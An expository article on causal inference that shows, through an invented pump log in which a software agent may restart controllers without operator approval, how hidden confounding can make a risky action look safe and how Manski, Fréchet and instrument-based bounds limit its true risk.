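# Bounding the risk of an agent's action when hidden confounding cannot be ruled out

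## How hidden confounding makes a risky action look safe

Suppose someone uses past records to estimate how dangerous an action is. Hidden confounding occurs when something missing from those records influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The harm rate in the records then depends on both the effect of the action and the judgement of the people or programs that chose it.

Hidden confounding is familiar from medicine, where doctors choose treatments for reasons that aren't recorded. It also arises for software agents that act on machines or accounts, because the easiest evidence to get about a proposed action is usually a log of earlier times somebody took it, and the log may not record why they did. Even when we can't rule out a hidden factor, we can compute a range that must contain the action's risk. We can also calculate how strong the factor would have to be for an action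 that looks safe to be dangerous.

### The pump log

The example is an invented water utility. Each of its pumps has an electronic controller that slowly accumulates faults, and a software agent can restart a controller remotely while the pump keeps turning. So far the agent has only proposed restarts, and a human operator has approved or declined each one. Operators approved 5,000 of the 10,000 proposals in the log, and 100 of those pumps (2%) failed within a day. They declined the other 5,000, and 400 of those pumps (8%) failed within a day. All the pumps are the same model and age and carry the same load, so nothing in the log distinguishes the cases before the operator decides.

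The utility now wants to let the agent restart controllers without asking. Harm means a pump failure within a day. The baseline, which is what would be done without the proposed action, is to leave the controller alone until a technician's next visit. In the log, restarted pumps failed a quarter as often as the others, so the decision looks easy.

The utility needs to know the *action risk*, which is the probability of harm if the agent restarted the controller in every case of a stated population, here all 10,000. The 2% is instead the harm rate among the cases in which an operator chose to restart. To distinguish the two, statisticians give each case two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the outcome with the restart and Y(0) the outcome without it; each is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe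 estimating effects as, in a sense, a missing data problem, because each case receives one treatment and its response to the other is never seen. They also assume that a case's outcomes do not depend on what happens to other cases. This assumption would fail here if two pumps fed the same main and one had to take over the other's load.

Write A = 1 for a restart, A = 0 for no restart, and Y for the outcome in the log. The action risk then splits into two parts:

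P(Y(1) = 1) = P(A = 1) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1) + P(A = 0) × P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0)

The log contains three of the four quantities on the right: 0.5, 2% and 0.5. The fourth is the failure rate that the 5,000 pumps left alone would have had if operators had restarted them. The log doesn't contain this rate because nobody restarted those pumps. Taking 2% as the action risk assumes that the missing rate is also 2%.

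The gap between the two rates is easy to see when both outcomes are specified for everyone. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, specify them for an imaginary family of twenty who may or may not receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone received a transplant, and ten would die if no one did, so the operation has no average effect on deaths. But seven of the thirteen who received a heart died, compared with three of the seven who did not, and an observer who saw only those figures would think the operation was harmful.

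### What the operators noticed

Suppose the operators could listen to each pump over an audio line that the utility never recorded. They usually approved the restart when the pump sounded normal and declined it when the pump sounded wrong, because they thought a malfunctioning pump should not lose its controller even for a few seconds. The following split reproduces the log exactly.

| What the operator heard (unrecorded) | Restarted | Failed | Left alone | Failed |
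|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump sounded normal | 4,500 | 45 (1.0%) | 500 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Pump sounded wrong | 500 | 55 (11.0%) | 4,500 | 396 (8.8%) |
| All cases, as logged | 5,000 | 100 (2.0%) | 5,000 | 400 (8.0%) |

In both rows, the restarted pumps failed more often, by a quarter. The totals in the bottom line show the opposite because nine in ten restarts went to healthy pumps and nine in ten refusals went to ailing ones. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

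Suppose also that, apart from the influence of the sound, pumps were restarted at random. Then the rates in each row apply to every pump in that row, so we can calculate the missing number. Of the 5,000 pumps left alone, 4,500 would have failed at a rate of 11% if restarted and 500 at 1%, for a total of 500 failures, or 10%. The action risk is therefore half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. The same calculation gives a baseline risk of 4.8%. An agent that restarted every controller would cause about 120 more failures per 10,000 cases than one that left them all alone, even though restarting appears from the log to reduce failures substantially.

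The sound of the pump is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both which action was taken and the outcome. It affected the *propensity*, the probability that an operator took the action in a given case. The *nominal propensity* uses recorded features only, and here it is 50% for every pump. The *true propensity* also uses the hidden factor, and it is 90% for a pump that sounded normal and 10% for one that did not. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) defines the true propensity slightly differently, by conditioning on the potential outcome itself, which here is whether the pump would break if restarted. That definition is natural because operators were less likely to restart the pumps that a restart would have broken. They restarted 100 of those 600 pumps (17%), compared with 4,900 of the other 9,400 (52%).

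*Unconfoundedness* is the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded features X, the choice of action was unrelated to the outcomes each action would have had. In symbols, (Y(0), Y(1)) is independent of A given X. Under this assumption, the restarted pumps are a fair sample of all pumps with the same features, so their failure rate is the action risk. Choosing which pumps to restart by coin toss, rather than by the operator's judgment, would guarantee that the assumption holds. Unconfoundedness is also called exchangeability or ignorability. Rosenbaum and Rubin's "strongly ignorable" adds the requirement that every case had some chance of each action.

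Hidden confounding can make an action look safer or more harmful than it is, depending on how the people who chose it used what they knew. In an example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the death rate, but doctors prescribe it mostly to patients at high cardiovascular risk, so those who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not. This kind of error makes people refuse a useful action. For a safety judgement, the dangerous case is the pump log, where competent people withheld the action when it would have done harm. The action's record looks good because of their skill, which is lost when an agent replaces them.

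Such cases also occur in real medical data. Kallus and Zhou describe the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial of hormone replacement therapy side by side. The observational study suggested 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women on the therapy, but the investigators had to stop the hormone arm of the trial early because the incidence of that disease was dangerously high. Caruana (2017) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. Their risk was lower because doctors considered them very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

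The unrecorded judgement can also come from an automated system. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that write to a memory as they work, includes a counterexample in which the system writes only when a separate verifier is confident, and nobody logs the verifier's confidence. The written cases later show lower error than the unwritten ones. Writing may have reduced the error, or the verifier may have been more confident on cases that were already easy.

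### A masked game of Pong

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the same situation into the video game Pong. Their demonstrator was a strong, already trained agent that saw the whole screen. A second agent, the learner, learned from the demonstrator's recorded play, but the researchers hid part of the screen from the learner, including the opponent's paddle and the score.

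The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and could not return it. The learner's version of the records leaves out the opponent. In it, centre shots mostly won the point, so they appear more effective than they are. The opponent's position is the hidden confounder because it influenced both the demonstrator's choice of shot and whether the shot succeeded.

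Suppose a centre shot wins 90% of the time against a cornered opponent and 10% of the time otherwise, and the opponent is cornered a third of the time. If a demonstrator plays the shot only when the opponent is cornered, the recorded win rate will be 90%. A learner that copies the shot without seeing the opponent will win about 37% of the time.

The scores in the experiment are weaker evidence than the mechanism. Two standard learners trained on the masked records ended at −20.8 and −20.4 points, no better than random play, while the demonstrator averaged +20.8. But a third learner, which played the masked game itself and never used the demonstrator's records, also ended at −20.8 after the same million steps. The masked game is hard to learn with or without confounding, and Li and colleagues note that this third learner starts to improve after about three million steps. Over all twelve Atari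 games they tested, on a scale where random play is 0 and the demonstrator 1, it averaged 0.13, against 0.10 and 0.09 for the learners trained on the demonstrator's records. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and in a few games, such as Gopher, the confounded records helped. Pong does illustrate well how the false impression arises, and the learning algorithm that Li and colleagues propose has to withstand that mechanism.

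### Why more records do not help

Collecting more data in the same way gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate among pumps that operators chose to restart, but does not bring that estimate closer to the action risk. With 5,000 restarts, the usual 95% confidence interval for this failure rate runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. With 500,000 restarts chosen by the same operators in the same way, it would run from about 1.96% to 2.04%. The action risk is 6% in both cases.

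More data can make matters worse if people mistake precision for safety. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that when the bias from confounding does not shrink as the sample grows, a statistically significant result becomes less informative about the causal question, and in the limit provides no information about it. Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, reaches a similar conclusion with a short argument. Suppose the real cause of an outcome is unrecorded, but the records contain other variables associated with that cause. As the sample grows, the probability that a standard test will detect an association between such a variable and the outcome tends to 1. An analyst who takes detection as proof of causation therefore becomes almost certain to draw the false conclusion. Ramos points out that repeating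 the study does not prevent this error, because the association is real and will appear again.

Recording more *features* of each case is better than recording more cases. If the utility had stored the audio, it could have compared similar cases and found the harm. Kallus and Zhou grant that richer medical records make unconfoundedness more plausible, but they doubt that it ever fully holds in practice. No number of features makes it safe to ignore hidden confounding. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested two modern adjustment methods against 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, using more than 5,000 features per user. Neither method could reliably recover the effects that the experiments had measured. Advertising is a hard case because platforms try to show advertisements to the people most likely to respond, but an operator who approves only the promising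 restarts is selecting cases in much the same way.

### Why the log cannot settle the question

The utility cannot test for unconfoundedness using the log alone, because the log has no data on the missing term in the equation above. Suppose two utilities have identical logs. At the first, operators decided which pumps to restart by coin toss, and the 5,000 pumps they left alone would have failed at a rate of 2% if restarted. At the second, operators decided by listening to the pumps, and the rate would have been 10%. Any test computed from the logs would give the same result at both utilities, even though only the first is unconfounded.

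Hernán and Robins call verification "logically impossible" because it would require comparing the outcomes of the treated with outcomes that the untreated never had. Adding recorded variables does not change this, since the comparison within each finer group needs the same missing outcomes. They say the effect is not *identifiable*, meaning that the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Choosing among those values requires an assumption from outside the data.

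Evidence from outside the log can detect hidden confounding better than the log alone. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose a test of whether the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated cases is the same in the observational records as in a randomised trial. In the pump log, restarted pumps failed 6 percentage points less often than the rest. In a trial they would fail 1.2 points more often, and a large enough trial would expose the conflict. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small trial may miss a discrepancy. The comparison also assumes that the effect is the same for the cases in the log and those in the trial.

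Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, test for hidden confounding without a trial, but they need records from several environments, such as different hospitals or, here, different control rooms. They assume that the way people choose the action and the way outcomes come about vary independently from one environment to the next. A hidden confounder can make the two appear to vary together, which a statistical test can detect. The independence assumption is itself open to doubt, and a positive result does not show which assumption has failed. Karlsson and Krijthe also note that analysts can try to falsify unconfoundedness only in some settings, but can always ask what would follow if it were wrong by a given amount, even with a single log and no trial.

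### Bounding the risk instead

An analyst who gives up unconfoundedness can replace the single figure of 2% with a range in two ways. The first places no limit on the hidden confounder and lets the missing failure rate be anything from 0 to 100%. Sampling error aside, the resulting range is certain to contain the action risk in the logged population, but it is wide, and Kallus and Zhou call decisions based on it highly conservative. The second limits how strong the confounder's effect may have been, for instance by capping how far the true propensities can lie from the nominal 50%, and computes the worst risk that the cap allows. This range is narrower, but its reliability depends on how well the cap is justified.

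## Stating the safety judgement that is to be tested

Suppose an analyst tells the water utility that restarting controllers carries a risk of at most 5%. The utility still can't decide whether to let the agent act alone, because it hasn't said what risk it would accept or what it would do instead. Before anyone computes a bound, the utility has to specify the action, the harm, the time horizon, the population, the baseline and the threshold.

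### Six choices

The agent must carry out the action in the same way as the people in the log did. If operators slowed a pump before restarting its controller and the agent will not, the log records a different action from the agent's.

A definition of the harm needs a time horizon, because restarting could look worse than doing nothing over an hour and better over a month. A one-hour window, instead of the utility's one day, would include mostly failures that the restart itself sets off, while a one-month window would also include failures from faults that a restart would have cleared.

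The population is the 10,000 logged proposals. An agent that no longer needs approval might propose restarts more often, or for pumps in worse condition, which would change the risk. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives an example of outcomes differing after only a small change in setting. In the TARGET osteoarthritis trial, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. Even among patients who took lumiracoxib, outcomes differed between the two parts of the trial. Dawid and Senn think the direction of an effect may still carry over to new patients when its exact size does not.

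*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action or policy, and the natural choice of this baseline depends on the question. For a medicine it may be a placebo, and for a negligent decision it may be standard clinical practice. The utility could compare restarting every controller with leaving every controller alone, or with letting operators go on deciding case by case. The choice affects how far hidden confounding can distort the comparison. The log directly gives the failure rate under the operators, which was 500 of the 10,000 pumps, or 5%, but the risk of leaving every controller alone, like the risk of restarting every controller, depends on outcomes that never happened. The utility wants to know what the restart itself does, so its baseline remains leaving the controller alone.

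The utility should have a reason for its threshold. For example, if its crews can repair 300 pumps in the time that 10,000 proposals arrive, a risk above 3% would leave some pumps broken. The utility should set the threshold before it sees the bound, or it may be tempted to pick one that the action just passes.

### Two judgements that can disagree

The utility can now state two safety judgements. The *threshold judgement* is that the action risk is below 3%, or P(Y(1) = 1) < 0.03. The *comparison* is that the action risk is no higher than the baseline risk, which is the risk without the action, or P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(Y(0) = 1). If the baseline risk were 8%, a restart with a 5% risk would pass the comparison but fail the threshold judgement. If the baseline risk were 0.5%, a restart with a 1% risk would pass the threshold judgement but fail the comparison.

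Taken at face value, the log supports both judgements, because 2% is below 3% and also below 8%. Both are false if the operators were listening to the pumps, since the action risk is then 6% and the baseline risk 4.8%. But they don't fail at the same point. Let m be the failure rate that the pumps left alone would have had if restarted, and k the failure rate that the restarted pumps would have had if left alone. Half the pumps are in each group, so

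action risk = 1% + m/2

baseline risk = 4% + k/2

The threshold judgement holds as long as m is below 4%, and the comparison holds as long as m is no more than 6% + k. If m were 5%, the threshold judgement would fail but the comparison would still hold, whatever the value of k. Here, a weaker hidden confounder is therefore enough to overturn the threshold judgement than to overturn the comparison. With a more lenient threshold, such as 10%, the comparison could be the easier one to overturn.

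The comparison requires two missing rates, one more than the threshold judgement. But if Dawid and Senn are right about what carries over, the comparison is more likely to remain true for next year's pumps, because it depends only on the direction of the effect.

### Average risk and counterfactual harm

Both judgements concern average risk, and neither says how many pumps the restart would break that would otherwise have been fine. This share is the *counterfactual harm*, "counterfactual" because it depends on what would have happened under the action not taken. In symbols it is

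H = P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0)

Restarting can also save pumps that would otherwise have failed. If B is the share it saves, the action risk minus the baseline risk equals H − B. An average effect of zero could therefore mean that restarting harms no pumps, or that it harms many and saves just as many.

Suppose the true risks are 2% with the restart and 8% without it. Every harmed pump fails if restarted and survives if left alone. The first condition limits H to at most 2% and the second to at most 92%, so the upper limit is 2%. The lower limit is zero, because the pumps that fail if restarted might all have failed anyway. The table gives the two extremes for 10,000 pumps.

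| | Fail either way | Fail only if restarted | Fail only if left alone | Never fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 200 | 0 | 600 | 9,200 |
| Most harm | 0 | 200 | 800 | 9,000 |

In both rows 200 pumps fail if restarted and 800 fail if left alone. Writing p₁ for the action risk and p₀ for the baseline risk, the general rule is

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ H ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

These are the Fréchet bounds, also called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. With risks of 6% and 4.8%, H is between 1.2% and 6%, so restarting every controller would certainly break some pumps that would otherwise have survived.

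Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the harm of an AI system's decisions in the same way, but the bounds they give for it are actually bounds on the share of cases that turn out well under both decisions. For risks of 2% and 8%, those bounds would put the harmed share between 90% and 92%, although only 2% of pumps fail after a restart.

Even a perfect experiment cannot narrow the range from 0 to 2%. Randomisation identifies p₁ and p₀, but both rows of the table would produce the same trial results. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the harmed share only in degenerate cases, where at least one of the two actions has a certain outcome for almost every combination of recorded features.

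Recorded features can narrow the range for the share harmed. Kallus applies the bounds within each group of similar cases and then averages, so any group that does worse on average under the action raises the lower limit. In data on unemployed people in France, switching from private to public job counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed by this switch was zero without recorded features but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

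The harmed share is one of a family of quantities called *probabilities of causation*. Another, the *probability of necessity*, is useful after an accident. It is the probability that a pump that was restarted and failed would have survived without the restart. Suppose a trial has established that the baseline risk is 4.8%, or 480 pumps in 10,000. Operators left 400 of those 480 alone, so the other 80 were restarted and would have failed anyway. Of the restarted pumps, 100 failed. The restart must have caused at least 20 of those failures, and it may have caused all 100 if none of the 80 were among them. The probability of necessity is therefore between 20% and 100%.

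Xie and Li (2026) show in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* how partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow such ranges. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) give a more general method in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*. It works with any mix of experimental and observational data, though the exact computation can be very slow.

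### Whether decisions should depend on the harmed share

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and these make up 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first treatment, and that an algorithm that uses only outcome rates can't represent this preference. They propose subtracting from the expected utility the expected harm multiplied by λ, a number that represents aversion to causing harm.

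For the pumps, with true risks of 2% and 8%, the advantage of restarting becomes 6% − λH. Since H is at most 2%, this is positive whenever λ is below 3. A utility would therefore not need to know H exactly to favour restarting if it counted a failure it caused as less than four times as bad as one it failed to prevent.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, make the case from the patient's side. If 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial, the drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, everyone would accept it in the first case, but many would refuse it in the second. Kallus similarly argues that a policy change with no average effect may still hurt a sizable group, and so shouldn't be called harmless.

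Mueller and Pearl add that confounded records can help to measure the harm. In their invented example, 49% of men survive in a trial if given a drug and 21% if not. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug and 30% avoid it, and 70% of each group survive. Men who choose the drug and survive are therefore 49% of all men. This equals the survival rate in the trial's drug arm, so the men who avoid the drug would all die if they took it. Since 70% of them survive without it, 21% of all men would live without the drug but die with it. From the trial alone, this share could be anywhere from 0 to 21%.

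Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, reply that a rule which penalises counterfactual harm will in general let more people die, because it sometimes rejects the option with the lowest death rate. Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", illustrate this objection with Mueller and Pearl's figures for men. A doctor who gives the drug only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm would withhold it from these men, because the 49% chance of benefit is less than three times the 21% chance of harm. Then 21% of the men would survive, compared with 49% if all of them took the drug.

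Supporters can answer that a death caused by the doctor is worse than a death caused by the disease, so the two shouldn't count equally. Sarvet and Stensrud anticipate this and object that nobody can observe which patients the treatment harmed, so nobody can check afterwards whether a policy achieved its aim. They also point out that doctors who choose either of two treatments with equal average results normally meet the standard of care, even if each treatment harms some patients whom the other would have spared.

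Mueller and Pearl responded that only a counterfactual analysis would have found the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that an ordinary comparison of averages finds it too, if the analyst uses each man's own preference as a feature. The drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among men who would avoid it and raises it from zero to 70% among men who would choose it. Letting each man follow his preference gives 70% survival, better than treating all of them or none. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, when trial and records can properly be combined, the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether the data show any harm. Dawid and Senn doubt that this condition holds in practice, because people who enter trials differ from those who don't.

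This proof removes much of the disagreement about detecting harm, but not about how much weight to give it. It doesn't settle which of Richens and colleagues' two treatments to prefer. A trial couldn't settle that either, because both treatments would give the same results, and those results would be compatible with a harmed share anywhere from 0 to 20%. Telling the treatments apart would require knowing how they work.

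For the utility, average risk is the better basis for the main judgement, because an experiment can check it and because pursuing a lower harmed share may mean more failures overall. The harmed share is still worth reporting as a range, especially if someone has to answer for the failures that the agent causes. The threshold judgement also limits the harmed share. Since H never exceeds the action risk, a restart with a risk below 3% harms fewer than 3% of pumps. The comparison sets no such limit. If both risks were 5%, the restart could be harming no pumps or as many as 5% of them.

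### The harmed share when the log is confounded

The Fréchet bounds need the two true risks, which a confounded log doesn't supply. Any harmed pump in the log must either have failed after a restart (1% of all pumps) or survived without one (46%), so based on the log alone, H could be as high as 47%.

Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, narrows this range by asking the analyst how strongly the hidden factor could affect the outcome. For each action, the analyst states the lowest and highest rate of the outcome at any level of the hidden factor, which must account for all the confounding. In the pump log, the upper limit on harm depends on only one of these numbers, the highest failure rate M that any kind of pump could have after a restart. The pumps left alone would have failed at a rate of at most M if restarted, so

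H ≤ action risk ≤ 1% + M/2

If pumps that sound wrong are the worst kind, M is 11% and the harmed share is at most 6.5%. If an engineer could justify an M of 4%, the limit would fall to 3%. The log rules out values of M below the observed 2%, but it can't show how far above 2% the true value is.

Peña's example is an invented disease in which the hidden factor is membership of a minority group, which the law forbids recording. Based on the records alone, the share harmed by treatment is between 0 and 22%. A rough idea of the parameters lowers the upper limit to 18%, and knowing the two true risks would lower it to 12%.

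## Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden factor

The pump log does not contain m and k, the failure rates that the pumps left alone and the restarted pumps, respectively, would have had under the other action. An analyst who knows nothing about what the operators noticed still knows that each rate lies between 0 and 100%. Putting those limits into the equations for the two risks gives

action risk = 1% + m/2, which is between 1% and 51%

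baseline risk = 4% + k/2, which is between 4% and 54%

The action risk minus the baseline risk is −3% + (m − k)/2. It is lowest when m is 0 and k is 100%, and highest when m is 100% and k is 0. Restarting every controller could therefore lower the failure rate by as much as 53 percentage points or raise it by as much as 47.

The same steps work for any log of a yes-or-no harm. The harmed cases among those that received the action count in full, and the cases that did not receive it could all have gone well or all have gone badly:

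P(Y = 1, A = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, A = 1) + P(A = 0)

Statisticians call these limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who derived them in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a 1989 working paper published as a journal article in 1990. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, explains that an analyst has to be certain of a strong assumption about the missing term to get a single number, but can set limits on that term using assumptions that are easier to justify.

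Deriving a range when data and assumptions do not fix one value is called *partial identification*. The range from 1% to 51% is *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow it without more data or assumptions, because for every value in it, some possible set of 10,000 pumps with that action risk would have produced this log.

### Why the comparison always includes zero

For a yes-or-no harm, the range for the difference between the two risks is always 100 percentage points wide and always contains zero. We can prove this by taking the logged cases one at a time. We know each pump's outcome under one action but not the other, so restarting could have had only one of two effects on it.

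| Case in the log | Pumps | Possible effect of restarting on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted, failed | 100 | none, or caused it (0 or +1) |
| Restarted, survived | 4,900 | none, or prevented it (0 or −1) |
| Left alone, failed | 400 | none, or would have prevented it (0 or −1) |
| Left alone, survived | 4,600 | none, or would have caused it (0 or +1) |

In every row, one of the two possible effects is zero and the other is one unit away, so the range for the average effect over all pumps is one unit wide and contains zero. It runs from −(4,900 + 400)/10,000, or −53 points, to (100 + 4,600)/10,000, or +47 points.

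Every log of this kind is therefore compatible with an action that has no effect on anyone. If restarted pumps had failed at 0.1% and the others at 90%, the log alone would still not show that restarting was strictly safer. Manski bounds can establish at most that an action is no worse than the baseline, and only if every case that received the action went well and every other case went badly.

Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018) point out in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* that the difference in risk between two actions could be anything from −1 to +1 before anyone looks at the data. The log halves that range, but it can never show on its own which action is safer.

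### When a threshold can be settled

The threshold judgement, that the action risk is below 3%, involves only one missing rate. The range of possible values for the action risk is as wide as the share of cases that did not receive the action. In the pump log, half the cases did not receive it. The risk could be anywhere from 1% to 51%, so we cannot tell whether it is below 3%.

If operators had restarted 9,900 of the 10,000 pumps and 100 of the restarted pumps had failed, the action risk would be between 1% and 2%. The judgement would then hold even if all 100 pumps left alone would have failed after a restart. In general, the upper limit can be below 3% only if operators restarted more than 97% of the pumps.

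Showing that an action is too dangerous takes less evidence. The judgement that a restart is safe enough is false if more than 300 of the 10,000 pumps failed after being restarted. If 5,000 were restarted, that is a failure rate above 6% among them, whatever the operators noticed.

Recorded features do not narrow the range for the whole population, because averaging the ranges for the separate groups gives the original range back. They can still reveal a group whose bounds both fall on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the log included 2,000 pumps of a second model, and operators had restarted 1,990 of them with 20 failures. The action risk for that model would be between 1% and 1.5%. The utility could let the agent restart the controllers on those pumps without asking and have operators decide about the rest.

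### What an instrument adds

An *instrument* is a recorded factor that influenced which action was taken but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the utility's software sent each restart proposal at random to one of two control rooms, one more lenient than the other. The following figures add up to the original log.

| Control room | Restarted | Failed | Left alone | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
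| Lenient (5,000 proposals) | 3,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 176 |
| Strict (5,000 proposals) | 2,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 224 |

Random routing gave both rooms the same mix of pumps, apart from chance, so the action risk is the same in both. The Manski bounds on it are 1.6% to 41.6% from the lenient room's records and 0.4% to 60.4% from the strict room's. The action risk must lie in both ranges, so it is between 1.6% and 41.6%. In the same way, the baseline risk is between 4.5% and 44.5%, so the action risk minus the baseline risk is between −42.9 and +37.1 points.

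The range for the difference is now 80 points wide instead of 100. Swanson and colleagues show that, in general, the range is no wider than the share of cases that went without the action in one group plus the share that received it in the other. Here both shares are 40%. If the lenient room approved everything and the strict room nothing, both shares would be zero and the routing would amount to a randomised experiment. The difference in the invented example is only 1.2 points, so the rooms would have to come close to that extreme before the range excluded zero.

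This narrowing depends on two assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that the groups are comparable at the start, which random routing guarantees. *Exclusion* means that the instrument affects the outcome only through the action. This would fail if the lenient room also sent technicians out sooner, which random routing does not prevent. Swanson and colleagues note that neither assumption by itself improves on the bounds from the log alone.

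The data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. If one room's records implied an action risk of at least 30% and the other's implied a risk of at most 20%, at least one assumption would have to be false. Overlapping ranges, however, do not confirm the assumptions.

The range can remain wide even when the instrument is a real lottery. In 2008 the state of Oregon drew names from a waiting list for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Some winners never enrolled, and some losers got cover in other ways. Swanson and colleagues used the draw as an instrument for 18,854 people and estimated that the effect of cover on the chance of visiting an emergency department within 18 months lay between −28.7 and +45.2 percentage points.

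For visits with chest pain or a heart condition, which only 2.6% of people made, the range was −15.9 to +57.9 points. To narrow it, Swanson and colleagues first assumed that the draw never led anyone to do the opposite of what it encouraged. They then capped the missing rates, which are how often people whose cover did not depend on the draw would have made such a visit if their cover had been different. A cap of 5% gave −2.0 to +1.7 points. The whole range fell below zero only with a cap of 2%, which gave −1.5 to −0.1 points. Pump failures are also rare, and a safety judgement about them may also depend on how far the missing rate can plausibly exceed the observed one.

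### Assuming the direction of an effect

An engineer might be sure that a restart never breaks a pump that would otherwise have kept running. This is a *monotonicity* assumption, which Swanson and colleagues paraphrase as "nobody is hurt by treatment". It implies that at most 8% of the pumps left alone would have failed if restarted, and at least 2% of the restarted pumps would have failed if left alone. The action risk is then between 1% and 5%, the baseline risk is between 5% and 54%, and the difference is between −53 percentage points and zero.

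The assumption lowers the upper limit on the action risk from 51% to 5% by ruling out the harm the utility is worried about, so it can't serve as evidence that restarting is safe. If the operators were listening to the pumps, the assumption is false, and the true action risk of 6% is outside the range.

An engineer with the opposite view, that a restart never saves a pump, would conclude from the same log that the action risk is between 5% and 51%, which is above the 3% threshold.

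A weaker assumption leads to the same rejection. Swanson and colleagues review the economist Zahra Siddique's proposal to assume that people who depart from their assigned treatment make the correct decision on average. They doubt that this holds for Medicaid, because people have reasons to enrol or not besides avoiding emergency visits. It is more plausible for operators, who declined restarts to prevent failures. If their refusals were correct on average, at least 8% of the pumps they left alone would have failed after a restart, and the action risk is at least 5%. So a utility that trusts its operators' refusals should not let the agent restart every controller, even though the restarts those operators approved went well.

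*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* relaxes the usual requirement on an instrument by letting average outcomes differ between groups, but only in a known direction. Here the pumps can be grouped by the operators' choice. Suppose that, under either action, the pumps they left alone were at least as likely to fail as the ones they restarted. Then m is at least 2% and k at most 8%, so the action risk is between 2% and 51% and the baseline risk between 4% and 8%. The assumption removes most of the uncertainty about the baseline risk, but it doesn't lower the upper limit on the action risk, because it doesn't limit how much more often the pumps left alone would have failed if restarted.

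### Experimenting on part of the population

Experimental data can replace an assumption for part of the population. Suppose that for the next 10,000 proposals operators first state what they would do, and they would decline 5,000, as before. They then agree to random restarts among the 4,000 declined pumps that worry them least. If restarted pumps in this group fail at a rate of 9.75%, only the outcomes for the other 1,000 declined pumps remain unknown, and m is between 7.8% and 27.8%. Together with the logged restarts, this puts the action risk between 4.9% and 14.9%, which is above the threshold. The experiment narrows the range but breaks some pumps, and the utility has to assume that the new pumps are like the old ones.

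### Computing the bounds

Finding where two ranges overlap, as with the control rooms, does not always use everything in the data. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), first presented in 1994, describes a method that does and illustrates it with an invented lawsuit over PeptAid, an antacid. Its marketer mails free samples to a random tenth of a city's households, and researchers record who takes the drug and who has an ulcer within a month.

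| Outcome | No sample sent | Sample sent |
|---|---|---|
| Took PeptAid, ulcer | 32% | 14% |
| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 32% | 17% |
| Did not take it, ulcer | 4% | 67% |
| Did not take it, no ulcer | 32% | 2% |

Ulcers were more common among people who took PeptAid (50%) than among those who did not (26%). Manski bounds put the drug's average effect on ulcer risk between −41 and +59 percentage points. Using the random mailing as an instrument and taking the overlap of the ranges for its two groups narrows the bounds to −36 and +1. Balke and Pearl's method narrows them further, to −23 and −15, so the drug prevents ulcers on average, even though it appears to cause them.

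The extra precision comes from considering how the same people would behave with and without a sample. People who would get an ulcer if they took PeptAid fall into three groups. Without a sample, they would take it and get an ulcer (at most 32% of people), skip it and get an ulcer anyway (at most 4%), or skip it and stay healthy. With a sample, those in the third group would either take it and get an ulcer (at most 14%) or skip it and stay healthy (at most 2%). So at most 52% of people would get an ulcer if everyone took PeptAid, whereas the overlap method only limits this figure to 68%.

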